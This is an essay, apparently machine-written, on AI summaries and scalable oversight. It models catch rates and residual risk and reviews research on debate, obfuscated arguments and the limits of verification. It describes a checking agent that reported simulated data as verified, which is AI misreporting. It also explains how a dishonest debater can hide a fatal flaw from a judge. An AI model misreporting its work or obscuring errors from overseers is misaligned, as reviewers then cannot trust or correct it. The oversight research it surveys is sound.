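# Why AI summaries move the burden of verification onto trusting the summarizer

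## Reviewing work that is too long to read

AI systems now write more reports, mathematical proofs and software than the people responsible for them can read in full. A common remedy is to have an AI system summarize the work. This saves time, but when a single error would make the work unusable, a summary can replace reading only if the summarizer reliably finds such an error and puts it where the reader will see it. On this argument, the reader's main task becomes overseeing the summarizer rather than checking the work.

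The *producer* is the AI system that made the work. The *output* is the finished report, proof, code change or analysis, together with the record of how the producer made it, such as the calculations it ran and the files it consulted. The *summarizer* is the AI system that reads the output and writes a short account of it. It may be the producer itself, as when a coding system ends a job with a few paragraphs on what it changed. The *reviewer* is the person who must accept or reject the output. In a *full review*, a person reads the whole output. People who read everything still miss some errors, so full review is a demanding but imperfect standard of comparison.

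Researchers in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI with the help of AI, began working on summaries early. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarize whole novels and had people judge its work without having read the books. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes with a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so that they had to rely on an AI assistant to answer questions about it.

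### Output and the time to read it

Researchers in 2021 and 2022 had to create this shortage of reading time on purpose, but by 2026 it had become ordinary. It is best measured in software, because most companies already have a second person review each proposed code change (a *pull request*) and keep logs of the process. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer about doubled.

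The company closed the gap partly with more human review but mostly with automation. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human review also became less detailed. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

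It is clear from the logs that human reading fell behind, but not that the code got worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that such measures miss defects and incidents. The company was also unusually favourable to AI tools, with no limit on their use, so other firms may see a smaller increase in code.

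Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Among those who had worked before AI-written code arrived, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. In the same group, 47% said they now more often gave a change a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. Developers who used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty, probably because the people with the longest queues were the most likely to try it.

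On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the average result used computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking time in ChatGPT Pro, a commercial version of OpenAI's chatbot, whereas experts typically need months or years to accept a major result. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported. Lean is a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, but a person has to read the proofs of the other results.

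*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) presents an economic model of research publishing in which readers can ignore a paper, trust it unchecked, or use some of their attention to verify it. When attention is scarce, the number of papers they can verify is their total attention divided by the attention one check takes, however many papers exist. As the effort of writing falls towards zero, the number of papers grows without limit and the share that readers verify shrinks towards zero. But if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing, readers verify a wider range of papers than before. A summary that takes minutes to read seems to reduce the effort of checking in this way, provided that reading it amounts to checking the work.

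### Guide, record, substitute

Whether a summary moves the burden of verification onto trusting the summarizer depends on how the reviewer uses it. A reviewer can use it as a *guide* to decide where to start and which passages to read slowly, and then read the output itself. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 79% of the developers who answered a question on how they use AI in review said they use it to understand a change and guide their own reading. OpenAI published a list of abstracts for the same purpose alongside its manuscripts. The list ran to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found even that overwhelming, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

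A summary can also serve as a *record* of what happened for anyone who needs it later. OpenAI released summaries of some of the model's reasoning, which may help a historian or an auditor but are no basis for accepting a proof. An omission from a record does little harm until someone looks for the missing part.

A reviewer who uses the summary as a *substitute* accepts or rejects the output based on the summary, and opens the output only if the summary gives a reason to. Kuhle's readers do this when they ask an AI system for the consensus of a literature instead of reading the papers. The argument about trust applies only to substitution, because a reviewer who reads only the summary has no way to find an error it leaves out, while one who uses it as a guide to reading the output may still find the error.

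In practice, a guide to review can become a substitute for it without anyone deciding that it should. In the same survey, 46% of developers said that at least half the time they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Newman and colleagues count overreliance among the most severe problems with AI review, and it is the only one on that list for which developers offered no helpful remedy. Worry is a poor measure of how many errors slipped through, but it suggests that people under time pressure find it hard to use AI as a guide without letting it replace their own review.

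Sometimes a reviewer has little choice but to rely on an AI's assessment. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who could make no sense of the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. His colleague, the mathematician who wrote the article, gave the release to ChatGPT and got the verdict that at least one of the prominent results was "a serious hallucination". The verdict may be right, but before acting on it, a reader who cannot follow the proof would have to find out how often ChatGPT is right about such things instead of checking the mathematics.

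### Errors that change the decision

How much an omission matters depends on which error is omitted. A *decisive error* is one that by itself should change the reviewer's decision, however good the rest of the output is. Suppose that a safety calculation subtracts a load that it should have added, making a weak structure look strong enough. The reviewer should reject the analysis even if every other page is exemplary. If the same document has a few clumsy paragraphs, the reviewer may ask for a rewrite, but the conclusion stands. A reviewer can judge the prose fairly well from a handful of pages, but those pages probably won't include the wrong sign.

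One day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from its release because of a wrong sign. The error had broken a central argument in one of them and, with it, a construction that the other two used. In the same round, OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, with changes that ranged from repaired proofs and corrected statements to the replacement of an out-of-date citation. The citation was plainly not a decisive error. The repaired proofs are harder to classify, because a gap that takes a week to close is still decisive for someone who must choose today whether to build on the theorem. Whether an error is decisive depends on the decision the reviewer faces and has little to do with how hard the error is to correct.

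A summary can also be accurate and still omit a decisive error. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed recalled an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but broke part of how people ordinarily view their mail. The team noticed only after the change had gone into the code. A summary that described the change as a working fix would have been right about the original problem but useless to the person approving the change.

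### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, an AI system writes a 400-page safety analysis that an engineer must accept or reject. She can read the whole analysis, or read an AI-written summary and follow up any decisive error it reports.

| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Length of the analysis | 400 pages |
| Time for a full review | 20 hours |
| Share of decisive errors that a full review catches | 80% |
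| Share of analyses that contain a decisive error | 1 in 10 |
| Time to read the summary | half an hour |
| Time to follow up a reported decisive error | 2 hours |
| Cost of a decisive error that escapes | 1,000 hours of later work |

Everything is measured in hours so that we can compare the time the engineer saves by not reading with the time an escaped error wastes later. The summary is attractive because it takes half an hour to read, while the full work takes twenty. The table leaves out how good the summarizer is, which takes several separate quantities to describe.

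Suppose the summarizer reads 100 analyses, each of which contains a decisive error, and notices the error in 80 of them. Its *detection rate* (d) is then 80%. In 60 of those 80 cases, the summary states the error clearly enough for the engineer to act on, so the *reporting rate* (r) is 75%. In the other 20, the summary buries the error, perhaps in a remark near the end that some sign conventions would benefit from another look. The *catch rate* (s) is the share of decisive errors that reach the reviewer. It equals the detection rate times the reporting rate, which here is 60%.

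The two factors can fail for unrelated reasons. A summarizer may not detect that a load has the wrong sign, or it may detect the error and still produce a polished summary that barely shows it. Better engineering knowledge would help only in the first case, and a reviewer who sees only the finished summary cannot tell which happened.

The *false-alarm rate* (f) is the share of sound outputs in which the summarizer wrongly reports a decisive error. In the example, each false alarm takes up two hours of the engineer's time. A high catch rate means very little without this figure, because a summarizer that reported a decisive error in every analysis would catch all the real ones without helping her decide which analyses to reject.

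When the engineer signs, the quantity that matters most to her is the *residual risk*, the probability that an output contains a decisive error even though its summary reports none. This risk depends on both the summarizer and the producer, because a summarizer that misses four errors in ten does less damage when the producer rarely makes errors. She cannot determine the residual risk from the summary, because a sound analysis and one with an unnoticed error can have identical summaries.

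## The argument, step by step

The burden of verification moves only under two conditions. First, the output may contain a decisive error, and the reviewer cannot tell in advance where it would be. Second, the reviewer bases the decision on the summary alone. A wrong sign on page 212 of the engineer's safety analysis can then change her decision only if the summarizer notices and reports it. She can therefore act only on the decisive errors that the summarizer catches, and reading the summary more carefully does little to increase their number.

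So she has good reason to accept an analysis only if she has good reason to think the summarizer would have reported a decisive error. Her judgment now depends less on what she knows about structural loads and more on what she knows about how this summarizer handles them.

This reasoning has one gap, because an error sometimes shows in a summary even though the summarizer missed it. If the summary includes the result that removing a column makes a building stronger, the engineer will reject the analysis on her own judgement. But she can do so only when the error leads to an implausible result. The wrong sign in the example makes a weak structure look strong enough, which is probably the result she expected.

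The argument holds even if the summarizer catches every error, so it doesn't imply that the summary is worthless or that the engineer should go back to reading 400 pages. It also leaves open how hard the summarizer is to oversee. That may be easier than reviewing the work, since one summarizer can serve hundreds of outputs and the effort of testing it is spread across them. The conclusion also depends on both conditions. An engineer who knew that any decisive error had to be in a ten-page appendix could read just the appendix.

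### Reported errors and silence

If the summary reports a wrong sign on page 212, the engineer can check that page and the few that feed into it, and know in about two hours whether the error is real. If the summary reports no errors, the only direct way to check it is to read all 400 pages, which takes the 20 hours the summary was supposed to save.

The same asymmetry affects what she learns from experience. She discovers each false alarm when she follows it up, so after a few months she has a fair idea of how often the summarizer raises them. But she finds out about a missed error only if something goes wrong later and someone works out why, so a summarizer that misses many errors can still seem dependable to her.

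Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people to write short Python functions with a coding agent, an AI system that edits the code itself, and to run automatic checks before handing over each function. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants readily identified these defects. In other tasks, the checks did not cover the defect, so the code passed. Participants fixed only 28 of these 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

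A passed check leaves a person in much the same position as a summary that reports no problems. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, and in 65 of the 71 cases participants did further checking themselves. Much of this could not have exposed the defect. In one task, code that was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. A participant had to think of that test without any hint that refunds were the problem. Across all the silent defects, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not see what it meant.

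The result is more striking because the functions were short enough for participants to inspect in full. But success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

### The case that checking is easier than finding

Researchers in scalable oversight have long relied on reported errors being easy to check. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, gave the example that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. Jan Leike, a co-author, developed the idea further in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). He described a language model that writes an entire code base, with subtle bugs that people are bad at spotting. If a second model points to a suspicious line and gives an input that makes it fail, a person can confirm the bug far more easily than they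 could have found it.

Leike treats this as one case of a wider principle, that evaluating something is easier than producing it. His essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) gives examples from mathematics, sport, consumer products and hiring. Academic peer review is the example closest to reviewing long documents. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take a total of about 12. Separate committees that judged the same papers still agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time.

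This is good evidence that a short evaluation can detect real differences in quality. It is much weaker evidence about hidden errors, because two committees that both overlook a broken proof also agree with each other. Leike's essay offers a better comparison for hidden errors in the market for nutritional supplements, which is full of poor products. Buyers cannot tell whether a pill contains what the label promises without expensive laboratory equipment. Readers of a clean summary are in a similar position, since they see nothing wrong and have no easy way to check.

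Leike's argument is sound for errors the assistant reports, and he does not claim that it covers errors the assistant leaves out. In the 2023 talk, he said that a person can verify each reported bug but "might not find all the problems". If the assistant were perfect at finding bugs, evaluating the whole code base with its help would be easier than writing it. He called knowing when to trust the assistant a core open part of the approach. In the 2022 essay, he conceded that when code may contain a deliberately hidden flaw and nobody dares to run it before reviewing it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

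Even a reported error can be hard to check. Replying to an audience member, Leike acknowledged that proving a bug might require a complicated test case, and that a person might need another assistant to find errors in that test case. The engineer's two hours are realistic only when the report points to something she can judge for herself.

The early experiments mostly measured how many more errors people reported when they had assistance. Saunders and colleagues had people look for flaws in short summaries, and those who saw critiques written by a model found about 50% more. When OpenAI presented the results, Leike, Wu and Yeh acknowledged that the task was easy, since a person can evaluate such a summary unaided in about ten minutes. They hoped eventually to build assistants "that can be trusted" with all the cognitive labour of evaluation, so trust in the assistant was part of the goal.

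Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported a later experiment in which people had to decide, as a reviewer does, whether a piece of code was right or wrong. Some had help from a model trained to point out bugs, and none could run the code or write tests. Those with the model did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Leike called the result a "resounding 'maybe'". One possible reason is that a person who has to approve or reject code must interpret the absence of a convincing criticism as well as its presence. The measurements were also noisy, so the result may only reflect a small sample.

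For now, people can usually read the full material and judge a summary against it. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike noted that researchers can still read and understand what current models produce, and that many of their methods depend on this. He considers oversight an unsolved problem once researchers can no longer do so.

### What a clean summary is worth

Suppose the engineer receives 1,000 analyses, of which 100 contain a decisive error. A summarizer with a catch rate of 30% reports the error in 30 of them and produces a clean summary, one that reports no decisive error, for the other 70. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also produces clean summaries for 855 of the 900 sound analyses. Of the 925 clean summaries, 70 are of analyses with a decisive error, so the residual risk is 7.6%.

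The general formula follows the same steps. Let p be the share of outputs that contain a decisive error, s the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate:

residual risk = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the share of outputs with both a decisive error and a clean summary, and the denominator is the share with a clean summary.

Before the engineer opens any summary, the risk is 10%. A clean summary lowers it by about a quarter if the summarizer catches 30% of decisive errors, and to 1.2% if it catches 90%. A summarizer that never reports an error (s = f = 0) leaves the risk at 10%. So does any summarizer for which s equals f, because its clean summaries are as common for bad analyses as for good ones.

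The formula also shows why the engineer may be misled by her own records. Suppose she confirms a reported error in three of every 100 analyses. This would happen if the producer made a decisive error one time in ten and the summarizer caught 30% of them, or if the producer made one only one time in thirty and the summarizer caught 90%. False alarms would be almost equally common in both cases, so her records would look nearly the same. Yet the residual risk would be 7.6% in the first case and about 0.4% in the second. To tell them apart, she needs some independent information about the errors the summarizer missed.

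### When the summary may replace full review

Whether a residual risk is acceptable depends on how much time it would take to reduce it. A full review by a human takes 20 hours (T), the summary takes half an hour (t), and following up a reported error takes two hours (a). The full review finds 80% of decisive errors (h), and an error that escapes wastes 1,000 hours (c).

A full review costs T hours of reading plus an average of p(1 − h)c hours for the errors that the reader misses. In the example that is 20 + 20 = 40 hours per analysis. Relying on the summary costs t hours to read it, then a hours for each reported error, real or false, and on average p(1 − s)c hours for the errors that escape. Since the summary reports an error in a share ps + (1 − p)f of outputs, relying on it is cheaper when

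T − t − a[ps + (1 − p)f] > p(h − s)c

The left side is the working time the summary saves, and the right side is the extra damage from relying on the summarizer's catch rate instead of the human one. The comparison assumes that the engineer always judges a reported error correctly, that a full review raises no false alarms, and that repairing a known error takes the same effort whoever found it.

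With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the two sides are equal at a catch rate of about 0.61. The summarizer in the invented example catches 60%, just below that. As a rule of thumb, the summarizer's catch rate can be lower than the human's by about (T − t)/(pc), the hours saved divided by the average damage from accepting everything unread. In this example, that is 19.5/100, or roughly 20 percentage points.

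| What the engineer relies on | Chance of a decisive error when none is reported | Average cost per analysis at c = 1,000 hours | Average cost per analysis at c = 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 2.2% | 40.0 hours | 21.0 hours |
| Nothing: she accepts every analysis unread | 10% | 100.0 hours | 5.0 hours |
| Summary that never reports an error | 10% | 100.5 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Summary with a catch rate of 30% | 7.6% | 70.7 hours | 4.2 hours |
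| Summary with a catch rate of 60% | 4.5% | 40.7 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Summary with a catch rate of 90% | 1.2% | 10.8 hours | 1.3 hours |

When an uncaught error wastes 1,000 hours, each additional percentage point in the catch rate saves about an hour per analysis. An engineer who knows only that the rate is between 30% and 90% cannot tell whether using the summary will lose her 30 hours per analysis or save her 30.

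Human readers also miss errors, which the bare argument that an unreliable summarizer cannot replace reading ignores. Compared with a perfect reader (h = 1), the summarizer in the example would need a catch rate of about 0.81 instead of 0.61. If people reading the whole output found only 40% of decisive errors, close to the rate Dissanayake and colleagues measured for silent defects, a catch rate of about 0.21 would be enough. The measured rate comes from small programming tasks and may not apply to engineers reading safety analyses, but the comparison shows how much the required catch rate depends on the share of errors human readers find.

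This baseline may be lower for AI-written work than for human work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that training a model to win human approval removes the errors people notice, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Their argument is about AI systems that do safety research, and it is more a prediction than a measurement. If they are right, the summarizer has a lower standard to meet, but only because full review catches fewer errors. At h = 0.4, full review in the example takes 80 hours per analysis, twice as many as before. A summarizer trained to win the same kind of approval may also miss many of the same errors.

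Vigilance also varies over time. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code had come in between. This is weak evidence, because the second group had only six people, but it suggests that reviewers may catch fewer defects after a run of outputs with nothing visibly wrong.

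The bare argument also leaves out how much time is lost when an error escapes. If an escaped error loses the engineer 50 hours instead of 1,000, relying on the summary takes less time overall than full review, even at a catch rate of zero. She then loses about five hours per analysis to escaped errors and saves more than 19 hours of reading. That saving comes from skipping the full review, and she would save slightly more time by accepting every analysis without reading the summary. Reading it is worth the half hour only if its catch rate is at least about 12%. When an escaped error loses her 1,000 hours, a catch rate of less than 1% is enough, so a very poor summary can be well worth reading and still be a bad replacement for full review.

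People already adjust their checking in this way. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study put little effort into checking because the tasks felt low-stakes, and the researchers accept that such delegation may be reasonable when the consequences are limited. The stakes depend partly on what happens after approval. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in most fields, later experiments or experience in use expose errors that reviewers missed. An error in the safety assessment of a powerful AI system might be discovered only after the system's release, when the harm could be catastrophic. The formula works with averages, which suits a company that handles thousands of routine documents, but an engineer responsible for a single bridge has reason to demand a lower residual risk than the formula implies.

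### Summaries that speed up reading

The argument applies to summaries read in place of the full document, not to those used as a guide to reading it. Someone who knows the structure and main claims of a 400-page analysis will get through it sooner and may notice more. A summary kept only as a record does not affect the decision, so it saves no reviewing time.

The example even suggests that a guide can do more than save time. Suppose the engineer reads the 60% summary first, rejects the analysis if she confirms a reported error, and otherwise reads all 400 pages at her normal speed. If she still finds 80% of the errors that the summarizer missed, her average total falls from 40 hours to about 27.5, because an error now goes unnoticed only if both of them miss it. Those errors are probably harder for her to find too, but even if she finds only half of them, the total is about 39.5 hours,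 still slightly less than without the summary.

How much the reader relies on the summary depends on how it saves her time. If the engineer finishes in five hours because the summary helped her follow the calculations, she has still read everything. But if she saved the time by skipping 300 pages that the summary made look routine, she depends on its catch rate for those pages.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a guide of this kind in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Twelve people judged whether an AI agent that browses the web had answered questions correctly, using the agent's full log of actions and screenshots. For half of the questions, they also had an overview of what the task required. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the evidence. Participants who recognized a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average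 with the overview and 271 without it. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful improvement. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the overview and 3.6 without it.

These numbers are rough because there were so few participants, but the design of the overview plausibly explains them. Its marks came from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. One participant trusted the agent to have searched completely and could not really check that it had: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

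## When an error really could be anywhere

The argument about trust begins with the premise that a decisive error could be in any part of the output. This was assumed for the engineer's 400-page analysis. Whether it is true of a real document depends on how the parts support the conclusion and whether an error in one part would be visible in the others.

### Weakest links and averages

Some work fails if any part of it is wrong. A mathematical proof with one false step doesn't prove its theorem, and in a chain of calculations, a wrong sign near the start carries through to every later result. Other work is worth roughly the average of its parts. If five of the 200 entries in a restaurant guide are wrong, the guide is still useful, and a reader who checks 20 entries can get a fair idea of its quality.

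Weakest-link work quickly becomes unreliable as it gets longer. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 90% chance of a flawless result, the producer could get only about one step in 950 wrong. The producer in the engineer's example makes a decisive error in one analysis in ten. If every page mattered and errors fell on pages at random, that would be about one bad page in 3,800.

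Reading a random sample of pages can show roughly how common a problem is, but it can easily miss a single error. Suppose the engineer reads 40 of the 400 pages, chosen at random. If 20% of the pages are badly written, her sample will usually put the share between about 8% and 32%, which is close enough to decide whether to ask for a rewrite. If only one page has a wrong sign, she has a 10% chance of reading that page.

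Real errors cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that when AI agents do long tasks, a wrong step makes the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more outputs with no errors and puts more errors in the rest, so a reader who checks a sample of a flawed output is more likely to find an error.

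Readers can't always tell which kind of work a document is. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for New York State. He used a few key phrases in them to give himself enormous power, and the legislators who voted for the laws did not realize how much. They could have read nearly all of the text attentively and still missed those phrases.

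### Flaws that nobody can locate

In AI debate, a proposed oversight method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge who could not settle it alone. The hope is that a debater defending a false answer must rely on a false step somewhere, and that the opponent will point it out. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested this on physics problems, with people in all the roles. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they were unlikely to work out the answers themselves.

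To deal with evasive answers and ambiguous wording, the researchers first made debaters commit to specific claims and answer questions about what they had meant. Even under these rules, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated argument problem*, and as far as they could tell, someone could build such an argument for every physics question they studied.

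In their example from formal logic, a dishonest debater defends a false claim F by picking a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserting both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it is the second, and otherwise it is the first. The debater then splits each assertion into two in a similar way, using a new even-odds statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and any one that the judge picks has a 99.9% chance of being true. Still only one is false, and even the debater does not know which.

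The RSA-2048 example shows how an opponent can be certain that an argument has a flaw and still be unable to find it. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, so the honest debater can prove that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably tell which one could also find the factors, and widely used encryption depends on that being very hard. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* extends the example by dividing the range into many intervals and claiming that each contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the opponent has no better way to find them than to check every interval.

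Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to fool a judge, who might notice that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. They worried more about the physics arguments, which looked like honest ones. An honest debater may know that a conclusion is false because another method gives a different answer, or from long experience with similar problems. Neither reason shows which step of the opponent's argument is wrong, so the debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. A judge who checks only a few steps will almost certainly find no error, even in the flawed argument.

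Honest arguments were also long and fragile. The researchers laid out two, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument worked out. To reach the right verdict, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Barnes and Christiano described examples rather than success rates, and when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, a member of the team replied that nobody had tested this systematically. The dishonest debaters were also trying to deceive, and an ordinary producer may not be. Still, an argument can contain a hard-to-locate error by accident, and mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

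A summarizer can end up in the honest debater's position. Suppose a rough independent estimate suggests that the engineer's structure needs twice as much steel as the analysis allows for. The summarizer then has good reason to report a decisive error but can't tell her which page it is on. Instead of a two-hour follow-up, she needs a full review or a second analysis.

### Small arguments and robust ones

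Barnes and Christiano allowed two exceptions. People can trust an argument small enough that a search would find even a single flaw. They can also trust a robust argument, which is wrong only if it contains many flaws, because a few random checks would probably find one of them. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind.

Whether an argument is small depends on who searches it. An AI system can search 400 pages with little effort, so the safety analysis may be small for the summarizer even though it is large for the engineer. In that case, the hard part for the summarizer is recognizing the wrong sign when it reaches page 212.

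*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much robustness helps. In its example, a debater, Alice, defends a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. An opponent, Bob, picks papers to check. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers support the claim, but the claim is false. She must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted as support. If Bob picks at random from the papers she counted as support, each pick has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her, and ten picks have about a 94% chance, whether there are 60 papers or 60,000.

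If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one wrong paper overturns the majority. Each paper Bob checks has as little as a one-in-50 chance of exposing her, and he can be sure only if he checks all 50. For a proof with n steps, all of which must be right, the chance is as low as one in n.

The researchers describe all these cases using *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. If Bob picks a part at random using the best probabilities, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. ρ is 4 for the two-thirds majority, 50 for the narrow majority and n for the proof. When the supporting claims rest on further claims, d levels deep, the guaranteed chance falls to 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. With 99 claims under each claim and three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at each level, Bob still has at least a 1 in 64 chance of finding a false one in a single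 pass down the levels.

They also proved that no other way of choosing what to check can do much better. When every part of the work must be right, a checker has to check at least 80% of the parts, or 320 of the engineer's 400 pages, to reach the correct verdict 90% of the time. The proof assumes that the checker learns about the parts only by asking for judgements on individual parts, and that a judgement on one part reveals nothing about the others.

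Their debate rules exclude fragile arguments by making Alice lose if her argument is too sensitive to single errors. The earlier design in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) relies on a similar restriction. Excluding fragile arguments makes sense when each step depends on somebody's judgement, because people are rarely right about 100 such steps in a row. An engineer can follow this policy only in part, because a generous safety margin protects against small errors in the loads but probably not against a load with the wrong sign.

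### Whether checking is easier than producing

Leike's optimism about oversight rests on the principle that checking work is easier than producing it. John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this principle comes from a biased set of examples. NP is a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as solving an equation or finding a password, and most computer scientists believe that some of these solutions are hard to find. This supports the principle only for problems chosen because their solutions are easy to check, not for problems in general.

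His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, since a single instruction is enough, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it halts.

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that people's confidence in checking comes from ordinary life. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the work that went into committing it. He thought Wentworth's example showed only that borderline cases are hard to judge. Making a pile of sand more than six inches tall is easy, because you can make it twelve inches tall, but telling whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies is very hard. Someone who receives such a pile can ask for a taller one, just as someone who receives a program that might never halt can ask for a clearer one.

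Wentworth answered that this fails if someone is trying to deceive the checker, because a deceptive program will look clear. He added that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano responded that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability of being caught". He agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. An attacker can put all their effort into one hidden flaw, while the defender has to guard everything. But once someone reports a flaw, confirming it is usually easy. In entries to a contest for code with concealed malicious behaviour, he found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once someone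 pointed it out.

The halting example is barely relevant to a single long output. It rules out a procedure that works for every possible program, but the engineer has only one analysis to check and can send it back if she can't follow it. Christiano's reply applies directly to a single output, but it settles only what happens after someone has reported an error. His point about attackers and defenders describes the engineer's problem well, even when nobody is attacking.

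A meaningful chance of being caught is also a lower standard than hers. It may be enough to deter fraud or to train a producer to stop cheating, because both depend on results over many attempts. But she has to decide about a single analysis. After Christiano had left the discussion, another commenter objected that a report of no problems remains hard to verify, even if the AI has helped fix many problems before.

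### Traces of an error

In practice, an error in one part of an output can leave traces in another. A wrong load on one page, for example, may lead to totals that don't balance on another. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly answering questions that required research. Anthropic's model Claude read each run in full and recorded where the earliest error that led to the failure had entered, and whether anything in the run contradicted it.

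Errors tended to enter early. In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the median error entered 18% of the way through, so close reading of the first fifth of a run would cover only about half of the errors. A run and its finished report also follow different orders, so a wrong assumption from an agent's first few minutes can appear on any page of the report.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record already held evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. Usually an agent had received the evidence and never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of those, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reader who looked at the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 74%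 of all runs, though they did not rerun any with such a reader.

That estimate is probably too hopeful for a reviewer. All of the runs had failed, and evidence against an error is easier to recognize when the reader knows an error exists. Successful runs may also contain remarks that look like contradictions, so a summarizer that reported every one could raise many false alarms. The researchers had no human annotators to compare with Claude, although the step it chose was within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the 88 runs. They also dropped seven runs longer than 200,000 characters, reasoning that neither people nor models read that much in one pass, and a 400-page analysis is several times longer than that.

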